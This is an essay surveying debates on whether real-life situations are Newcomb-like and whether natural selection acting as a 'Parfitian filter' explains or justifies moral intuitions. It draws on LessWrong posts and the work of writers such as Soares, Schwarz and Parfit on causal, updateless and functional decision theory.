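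It's less clear that real punishment is like this. A commenter under *Crime and punishment* described a deterrent system as an attempt to guarantee in advance that whoever commits a crime will be punished. A legislature that foresees the problem can bind itself by ordinary causal means, by passing sentencing laws and paying judges to apply them. Mutually assured destruction, another entry on the list, is a clearer example. After a full nuclear attack, a government would have little to gain by destroying the attacker, but the enemy may have stayed peaceful until then only because it expected retaliation. No government has had to make that choice, so we don't know what one would do.

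*Crime and punishment* cites a study which concluded that people don't punish in order to deter crime. Several commenters found this unsurprising. One said that humans are built to enjoy punishing others properly, which deters crime whether or not anyone intends it. Another compared outrage to lust, which leads animals to have offspring they never planned, and suggested that outrage evolved in close-knit communities where it was easy to find the culprit. SilasBarta would say that the feeling that criminals deserve to suffer is what an acausal reason feels like from the inside. But a person who wants revenge for its own sake can take it at a loss while following CDT, so even the harder version doesn't show whether selection changed our values or our way of deciding.

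The choice of whom to punish doesn't settle the question either, because both accounts predict that people whom no threat could have deterred would be spared. The user Constant pointed out that punishing such people adds nothing to deterrence, which would explain why the law makes allowances for insanity.

### Hazing, addiction and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Hazing meets the stricter definition better than shoplifting or cheating. By the time you can haze anyone, earlier members have already hazed or spared you, and you can't change that now. If you would enjoy hazing the newcomers and won't get into trouble for it, then under CDT you should haze them. In SilasBarta's preview, hazing is a real-life Counterfactual Mugging, because your choice after losing has implications for people like you who might have won.

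The earlier members, however, weren't predicting anything about you. Their choice is connected to yours only because they may have reasoned as you do, and SilasBarta gives no evidence of how strong that connection is. If people commonly acted on this connection, hazing would die out quickly. When people do break the cycle, sympathy for the newcomers is a simpler explanation.

SilasBarta treated akrasia, or acting against your own better judgment, as a special case of hazing in which your earlier self hazes your later self. Someone with an addiction would most like not to have it, but given that they do, they would rather feed it than resist. Feeding it today means they will still have it tomorrow. SilasBarta thought the correlation was even stronger here than in ordinary hazing, since the people involved are the same person at different times.

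A commenter objected that the pain of resisting leads directly to the gain, and that akrasia is better described as hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to whatever is close at hand. Such a person might prefer wine in three months to cake in two, but two months later prefer cake now to wine in a month. Anyone could profit by charging them for each exchange. The commenter proposed CDT with a constant rate of discounting as the solution. SilasBarta replied that even with a constant rate, you can wish your past self had done something that you don't want to do now.

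He's right about that, but it doesn't make the problem like Newcomb's. Resisting today helps cause tomorrow's freedom, so anyone who cares enough about tomorrow has an ordinary reason to resist. For someone who doesn't, the only other reason to resist would be a link with their past selves, whose actions they already know.

Commenters had a similar dispute about the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. One said it didn't belong on the list, because even an accomplice who knows you won't defect has no reason to cooperate. Another replied that if your partner is an excellent judge of character who cooperates only with people they expect to cooperate, you are in Newcomb's problem. The first commenter agreed, but said this put Newcomb's problem on the list, not the Prisoner's Dilemma. This seems correct, because the ordinary game includes no such partner. With the payoffs that Frank and colleagues used,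 the partner would also have to be right more than 75% of the time for cooperating to have the higher expected payoff, well above the 60% or so that their experiment and similar ones suggest.

### Does Omega need backward causation?

Some readers suspected that the approach depends on a present choice affecting the past. Perplexed did not object to treating a choice as free at one level of description and determined at another, but still felt that something was wrong with stories about Omega. Perplexed wanted to analyse a choice by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method, which is to cut the causal links that lead into it and see what follows. Perplexed thought the cut should come as close to the choice as possible, and that stories about Omega seemed to move it earlier.

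Perplexed then retold the hitchhiker story with a robot, crediting the idea to the user timtyler. A robot in the desert needs its battery charged. A motorist stops, checks the model number, looks up the specifications online, and drives on, knowing that this robot doesn't reciprocate. Maybe the designer will build the next one differently. This version has no paradox, and Perplexed asked why people didn't tell it this way from the beginning. Someone suggested that the point was to explain to the robot why its battery wasn't being charged, which Perplexed called "either profound, or it is absurd".

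SilasBarta proposed an exercise in which you play Omega. Somebody gives you the source code of a program that will face the hitchhiker's choice. You read the code, rescue the program if you expect it to output "pay", and then run it. Unless the code uses random numbers, you can predict the output perfectly. The program still makes a choice in much the same sense that a person does, and nothing has travelled backward in time.

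Both stories remove backward causation, but they focus on different decision-makers. The designer has a simple causal problem, since building in reciprocity will cause motorists to charge the robot. The robot has to decide whether to pay once its battery is full, and the designer's good reasons for building in reciprocity aren't automatically reasons for the robot to pay. The designer's side of the story is enough for the claim about evolution. Natural selection can produce creatures that reciprocate without acausal reasoning by either the creatures or the process that shaped them.

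### How much people reveal about themselves

In 2014 Nate Soares made a broader case than SilasBarta, arguing that most decisions involving other people are Newcomb-like because our facial expressions, posture and tone of voice constantly reveal how we are going to decide, and others act on these signs. When he worked at Google and needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, he pitched it to each of them according to his model of how they made decisions.

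His main example is a job interview in which a candidate who comes across as confident gets a job worth $100,000. One who comes across as shy doesn't get it, and loses another $10 if they then act boldly, because the interviewer laughs at them. Once the interviewer has formed an impression, acting timidly is never worse than acting boldly and sometimes saves $10. But candidates who know they will act timidly look shy from the start, so those who reason this way don't get the job.

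Soares assumes that the first impression is always accurate, but accuracy slightly above chance is enough. If the interviewer reads candidates correctly with probability p, a candidate who will act boldly expects 100,000p − 10(1 − p), and one who will act timidly expects 100,000(1 − p). Boldness is the better policy whenever p is above about 50.003%. The 60% accuracy in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments would be more than sufficient, though people did no better than chance when Manson and colleagues kept the game secret until after the conversation.

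Commenters raised two good objections. First, a correlation between your manner and your later choice isn't enough, because your manner would also have to be different if you were disposed to choose differently. Second, some choices depend on things that happen after the other person has read you. If a hitchhiker hears a new argument for not paying after reaching town, the driver couldn't have seen its effect in the hitchhiker's face.

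Soares also concedes much to the causal side. He says that people usually handle these situations well because they value niceness, honour and fairness, which changes the payoffs, and that these tendencies may have developed in small tribes whose members met repeatedly. A CDT agent who knew about the interview in advance would commit to being bold. This leaves the claim that, at the moment of choice, an agent who reasons only causally and has no such values or commitments will sometimes give itself away and lose. That is a limitation of CDT, but it mostly doesn't affect people with ordinary human values.

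### Does Newcomb's problem ever occur?

Academic writers disagree about whether realistic cases matter. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, the abstract of a talk, says that cases where the decision rules disagree are rare, and that one can often deal with them by changing other parts of the problem's description. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* says it isn't important whether such problems could easily arise, as long as we clearly understand what one would involve.

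Thiago Coelho went further in an October 2025 blog essay, arguing that Newcomb's problem never happens and that anyone who thinks they face it should think again. He accused SilasBarta of misconstruing the problem. He considered the "would" in SilasBarta's definition too vague to capture anything, and pointed out that many people cheat on tests and go on to take more.

Coelho's own account comes from the philosopher Terence Horgan. To be in Newcomb's problem, you must know that you will probably act as predicted, and this knowledge can't depend on evidence about which act you will choose. Coelho thinks such knowledge is impossible. If you knew both the prediction and your act, you could infer that they match, but you would be relying on evidence about your act. You could instead rely on some law connecting the causes of the prediction with the causes of the act. If that law rules out deliberation,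 you have no decision to make, and if it allows deliberation, Coelho says, you can no longer be sure of the match.

This overlooks the predictor's track record. If a predictor has been right about 67 people out of 67, you have good evidence that it will be right about you, whatever you end up doing. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* suggests building such a predictor by running the game on two successive days and using a player's first choice to fill the boxes on the second day.

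Most of Coelho's argument concerns the label "Newcomb-like" and what a person can rationally believe while deciding. SilasBarta's claim about selection doesn't depend on either. Selection can favour a red flower that gives nectar to bees, even though the flower has no beliefs about its situation. The remark about cheats does matter to the selection claim, since a filter works only if it catches enough of them. Coelho's assertion that in real life you can always try to fool the predictor also matters, but Coelho gives no evidence that such attempts usually succeed, and the pooled Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suggest that they sometimes fail.

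## Does having been selected give anyone a reason to act?

SilasBarta describes how selection could have made people feel they should give something in return for past benefits, because those who felt otherwise left fewer descendants. Even if that explains the feeling, it doesn't show that people should act on it. Selection also explains why people crave sugar, but that doesn't give them a reason to eat more of it. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* mostly tries to explain moral intuitions, but its reply to Joshua Greene moves towards defending them.

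### The reply to Greene

Greene's dissertation reviews experiments in which people judge a moral dilemma and then have to justify their verdict. They usually point to some bad consequence, so the experimenters write the dilemma to rule that consequence out. The participants stick to their verdict anyway, and say they can't explain it but just know the act is wrong. Greene concludes that people rely too much on poor intuitions and we need to change how we think and talk about morality.

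SilasBarta draws a different conclusion. If selection made people pay for past benefits before anyone could examine why, we should expect them to stand by such choices even when they can't name a benefit. This only explains their behaviour, but SilasBarta also says that it is "far too strict" to require every decision to cause a future benefit, and that moral intuitions can lead us to take acausal links into account. He says the hitchhiker's wish to pay could be called a rationalisation, but that the mistake, if there is one, is failing to recognise the acausal benefit. He adds, however, that not everyone who falls back on moral principles is acting optimally.

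The defence needs a way to tell which intuitions track acausal benefits, and people's inability to give reasons for an intuition doesn't show that it does. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whom Greene cites, is known for a story about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many people condemn them but can't say why. Selection could have produced this aversion simply because inbreeding causes unhealthy children. If so, the intuition tracks an ordinary causal harm and misfires when contraception removes that harm, much as Greene would say. But a traveller who pays Omega might be equally unable to give a reason.

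It also matters who benefits, because an intuition that selection has consistently favored can still leave the person who has it worse off. One commenter under the post defined morals as the part of our utility function that "benefits our genes more than us". The hitchhiker pays a cent and survives, but when parents make sacrifices for a child, much of what selection favors is the survival of the parents' genes.

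### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

Parfit did not think an act is rational just because it comes from a useful disposition. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), his traveller never does anything that will be worse for himself and can't lie convincingly, so the driver doesn't believe his promise and leaves him in the desert. Parfit accepts that such a person would do better to become trustworthy. But in another example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Parfit thinks it is rational for the man to take the drug, but that what he does under its influence is irrational.

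The philosopher Richard Chappell brought Parfit's argument to LessWrong in August 2010. He imagined a demon that scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is too rational. Everyone in its power would be better off reasoning badly, but that wouldn't make their reasoning good.

A common answer is that such a demon sets an unfair test. In *Decision Theories*, the primer that links to SilasBarta's post, orthonormal (2012) considers Newcomb's problem fair because the outcome depends only on the action the predictor foresees, not on the process behind it. Chappell's demon punishes people for the process. The hitchhiker problem is fair by this standard, since Omega rescues anyone who will pay, whatever their reasons. So the demon example doesn't show that paying is irrational, only that a way of thinking isn't correct just because people who think that way do better.

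Wolfgang Schwarz, the decision theorist who wrote *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds a view close to Parfit's. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), he accepts that people who know they will face Newcomb's problem should bind themselves to taking one box, if they can. But he thinks that when the time comes, they carry out the plan like automatons, without deciding anything. If selection has bound us in the same way, paying Omega is more like a reflex than a decision, and we can be glad to have the reflex without thinking that it gives us a reason to pay.

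Schwarz also describes a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you make a one-time payment of $1. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's later paper, you should refuse, because people who would refuse are less likely to attract blackmailers. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since the blackmailer has already chosen you. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Appealing to evolution can't settle the matter either, because both sides can agree about which dispositions tend to do well and still disagree about whether a disposition's success makes the resulting act rational.

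### What later writers took from the post

In a January 2011 post on deontological decision theory, the LessWrong user Tesseract argued that ideally rational agents would adopt ways of deciding that make them ignore their goals, because they would achieve those goals better that way. One example was a student deciding whether to cheat. SilasBarta told Tesseract that the post repeated parts of TDT and UDT without mentioning them, and should have made clear that one student's decision doesn't cause anyone else's. Tesseract read SilasBarta's article and called its central idea "essentially the same". Tesseract also admitted to blurring the claim that ideal agents would have good reason to be moral with the claim that this is why actual humans are moral.

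One commenter objected that Tesseract confused moral reasons with historical explanations. The commenter wrote that evolution's goals "don't have normative power over your own goals", even when the two look similar. Another commenter asked why anyone should need a reason to be moral but not a reason to be selfish.

SilasBarta thought the first objection missed the point. He wanted to know why we classify some of our values as ethics, and whether we hold those values for their own sake. He answered that they are the values where we intuitively rely on acausal links, and that we hold them as a means to something else. But the second answer makes the objection harder to avoid. People who value ethics for its own sake don't need selection to give them a reason to follow it, but if ethics is a means to some further end, people who learn that it doesn't serve that end in their own case lose their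 reason to follow it.

*Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted* (August 2011) answers a related objection to consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their consequences. Critics say consequentialists would have to choose some act even though a general policy of choosing it leads to disaster. The post replies that the fault may lie in a short-sighted utility function or a poor decision theory, since a consequentialist who could foresee the disaster would have reason to avoid the act. This defends policies by their results, so it doesn't depend on whether selection favoured them. The link to SilasBarta's article is in a comment under the post.

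The 2012 primer comes closer to using decision theory as a foundation for ethics. In it, orthonormal asks why we still distinguish what we want from what is right if morality has no basis outside human brains. One possible answer is that an advanced decision theory, applied to what we want, produces many basic moral rules, just as it produces cooperation in some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a footnote, orthonormal adds that our moral rules exist for evolutionary reasons, some of which may involve decision theory.

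In the comments, orthonormal called this speculation, and said the results would give ethics a legitimate foundation if they matched our intuitions about what is right. If they didn't, we would have to look elsewhere. The user TheOtherDave suggested that we might instead have to stop taking the intuitions at face value, and orthonormal agreed. On this view, the decision theory would justify the rules, and evolution would only explain why we felt bound by them before anyone had the theory. But no one had worked out what the theory would recommend. According to the primer, it isn't known whether bargaining between such agents would end in fair splits or a pile-up of threats.

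The July 2018 comment took less from SilasBarta. It replied to a post arguing that the usual justifications of Bayesian probability assume your beliefs don't affect the facts you are uncertain about. The commenter recalled the older posts only to show that Newcomb-like problems are common, which doesn't tell us how to act in them.

### The Azathoth problem

If being a product of selection gives people reasons, it might give them a reason to have as many children as possible. The LessWrong user HonoreDB made this argument in *You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), which begins with a game. Omega shows you two boxes with $100 in each, and lets you take both or only box B. Omega also tells you that a god called Prometheus created you from a blueprint, and that he used only blueprints for people he expected to take box B alone. His predictions were very good, though not perfect. HonoreDB then replaces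 Prometheus with natural selection, which the post calls Azathoth, after the mindless god in H. P. Lovecraft's stories.

In the hitchhiker problem, Omega rescues only travellers who will pay, just as evolution preserves only lineages that reproduce. If you should pay Omega once you are safe, it seems that you should also have children now that you exist. HonoreDB adds that evolution would often favour cheating, rape or murder, and says you should weigh a lower chance of having existed against everything else you value. But HonoreDB hoped that somebody would refute the essay.

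SilasBarta's list of everyday cases includes the similar claim that you wouldn't exist unless you were willing to spread your genes. Taken literally, this is false, since plenty of people who don't want children exist. You wouldn't exist if your ancestors hadn't reproduced, but that depended on what they did, whereas Omega's rescue depends on what the rescued traveller would do.

One commenter argued that the problem is a version of the smoking lesion. In that problem, a genetic lesion tends to cause both smoking and cancer, and among people with the same lesion status, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers. If you enjoy smoking, you may as well smoke, because giving it up wouldn't remove the lesion. In the Azathoth problem, the lesion corresponds to genes that make people resist their evolved drives, and cancer to a lower chance of having been born. Deciding against children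 may be evidence that you carry such genes, but you have already been born, so the decision can't prevent your birth.

Another commenter thought the problem was still Newcomb-like. In the smoking lesion, the gene produces an urge, and once you have felt the urge, you learn nothing more about the gene from your decision. In Newcomb's problem, the money depends on the decision itself. Suppose a gene affects how people decide about reproduction. If it makes them decide against children, the ancestors you got it from would have had none, and you wouldn't exist. The reply was that those ancestors did have children, but the same gene can have a different effect in someone who has access to contraception or has heard a new argument. So the smoking lesion seems to be the better comparison for human beings.

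A third commenter compared the payoffs in two cases, using the usual Newcomb prizes of $1,000,000 and $1,000. In one case, Omega fills the first box according to a choice you know nothing about, but which matches yours 95% of the time. Taking one box is then worth $950,000 on average, and taking both is worth $51,000. In the other case, Omega goes by your parents' choice, which also has a 95% chance of matching yours, but you exist only because they took one box. You therefore know that the first box is full, and taking both gets you an extra $1,000.

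A reply pointed out that, by this reasoning, you would take both boxes whenever you could see the money, and the hitchhiker would keep the cent. So anyone who wants to pay Omega but not do what evolution selected for needs a better argument than "I already exist".

HonoreDB later suggested using parents' expectations instead of evolution, since some people might have a child only because they expect it to turn out a certain way. Unlike evolution, parents do make predictions, but in an ordinary conception they know nothing about how that particular child will decide, so their expectations can't sort children by disposition.

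### What an updateless agent would need to know

UDT might provide the better argument, because it compares policies without first assuming that you exist. Suppose that never existing has a value of 0, an ordinary life has a value of E, and having as many children as possible would make your life worse by k. Let q be your chance of existing under the policy of doing as you like, and r your chance under the policy of maximising your offspring. UDT recommends maximising when

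r(E − k) > qE.

If maximising would make your life a tenth less valuable, r has to be more than 11% higher than q. The difference between r and q depends on how closely your ancestors' behaviour was tied to the reasoning you are using now. Several commenters pointed out that our ancestors had never heard this argument. One imagined a planet where conditions stay the same for an enormous number of generations and no generation can leave messages for the next. People there might have good reason to think their ancestors had gone through the same reasoning. On Earth, r is probably almost equal to q.

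UDT also needs a value for E, and people may disagree about it. HonoreDB notes that some people would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. For them E is 0 in this calculation, and no sacrifice is worthwhile.

In a related puzzle, Omega leaves a box empty if you have a gene that most two-boxers carry. One commenter thought UDT's answer would depend on how Omega picks the gene. If updateless agents take two boxes, the genes that correlate with two-boxing will include genes for being an updateless agent. If updateless agents take one box, the correlated genes will include only those that lead to two-boxing in some other way, such as by causing compulsions.

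In Schwarz's Procreation case, I know that having children would make my life miserable, but I have reason to believe that my father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, I probably wouldn't exist, and I value existing even if I'm miserable. So under FDT, I should have children. Schwarz takes this as an objection to FDT, though a defender could accept the result. The case has little bearing on real families, because few fathers can have used FDT to decide.

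### Can an analogy support any conclusion?

One commenter accused SilasBarta of using a method that could justify anything. His earlier blog piece, *Ungrateful Hitchhikers*, had applied the hitchhiker problem to copyright. In that analogy, Omega stands for people deciding whether to create a work, and the rescue is their creating it. The payment is our continuing to respect their exclusive rights, even though the work already exists and is no longer scarce.

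The commenter used the same story to support the opposite conclusion. If Omega stands for people who give their work away on condition that others keep derivative works free, then paying Omega corresponds to releasing your own work freely, even though you could make money by copyrighting it.

SilasBarta replied that the second version lacked the crucial properties. People can already release free works on those terms under copyright, but nobody can restrict access to a work and charge for it without copyright or a similar system. He added that creators who want to make a profit aren't undermining themselves, because they couldn't use the free works anyway. This is the right kind of answer because it looks at what depends on what. But the original analogy has a similar weakness. Film studios respond to expected sales, and one viewer's willingness to copy films has almost no effect on whether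 a studio makes the next one.

Another commenter noted that two generations had grown up seeing nothing wrong with copying. This is surprising if moral intuitions detect acausal benefits and copyright provides one. SilasBarta could answer that copyright is too recent for evolution to have shaped our intuitions about it, but then those intuitions are no guide to copyright either way.

Another reader thought it was a legitimate concern that the moral theory could be used to rationalise, and spent two minutes looking for contradictory moral positions it could support, but found at best a case where two obligations of this kind clash. The theory is harder to misuse in this way as an explanation, because it requires a real population in which people who refused to pay did worse. Arguments about what we owe don't have this constraint, since almost any past benefactor can be treated as Omega. They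 need a separate test, which is whether the benefactor would have withheld the benefit from you if you had been disposed to refuse.

### Which disposition wins?

Even when having been selected does give someone a reason to act, the disposition to pay may not be the best one to have. In Schwarz's *Newcomb's Revenge*, a demon tries to predict what you would do in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if you would take both boxes there, and nothing if you would take one. Everyone does better to take both boxes in this new game. If they do, those who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000, and those who would have taken both get $1,001,000. Schwarz finds this demon no more far-fetched or unfair than the original predictor.

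If both predictors are perfect, being a one-boxer is better only if more than about 50.03% of your encounters are with the original predictor. You can't learn from decision theory whether they are. A commenter on Schwarz's blog replied that people constantly judge our character to decide whether to trust us, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. That seems right about trust. But a general readiness to pay can also attract blackmailers and cheats, so selection could favor the opposite disposition in a population that meets many of them. A disposition that helped our ancestors may therefore be harmful among different people.

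Like Perplexed, Schwarz thinks evolution could have changed what people care about instead of how they decide. For example, a proud blackmail victim who would rather bring down the blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay even when reasoning causally. For a world like ours, Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. If people are like that, a grateful traveller has an ordinary reason to pay the driver, because they want the driver to have the money. Selection may explain that wish, but the traveller could act on it without knowing anything about evolution.
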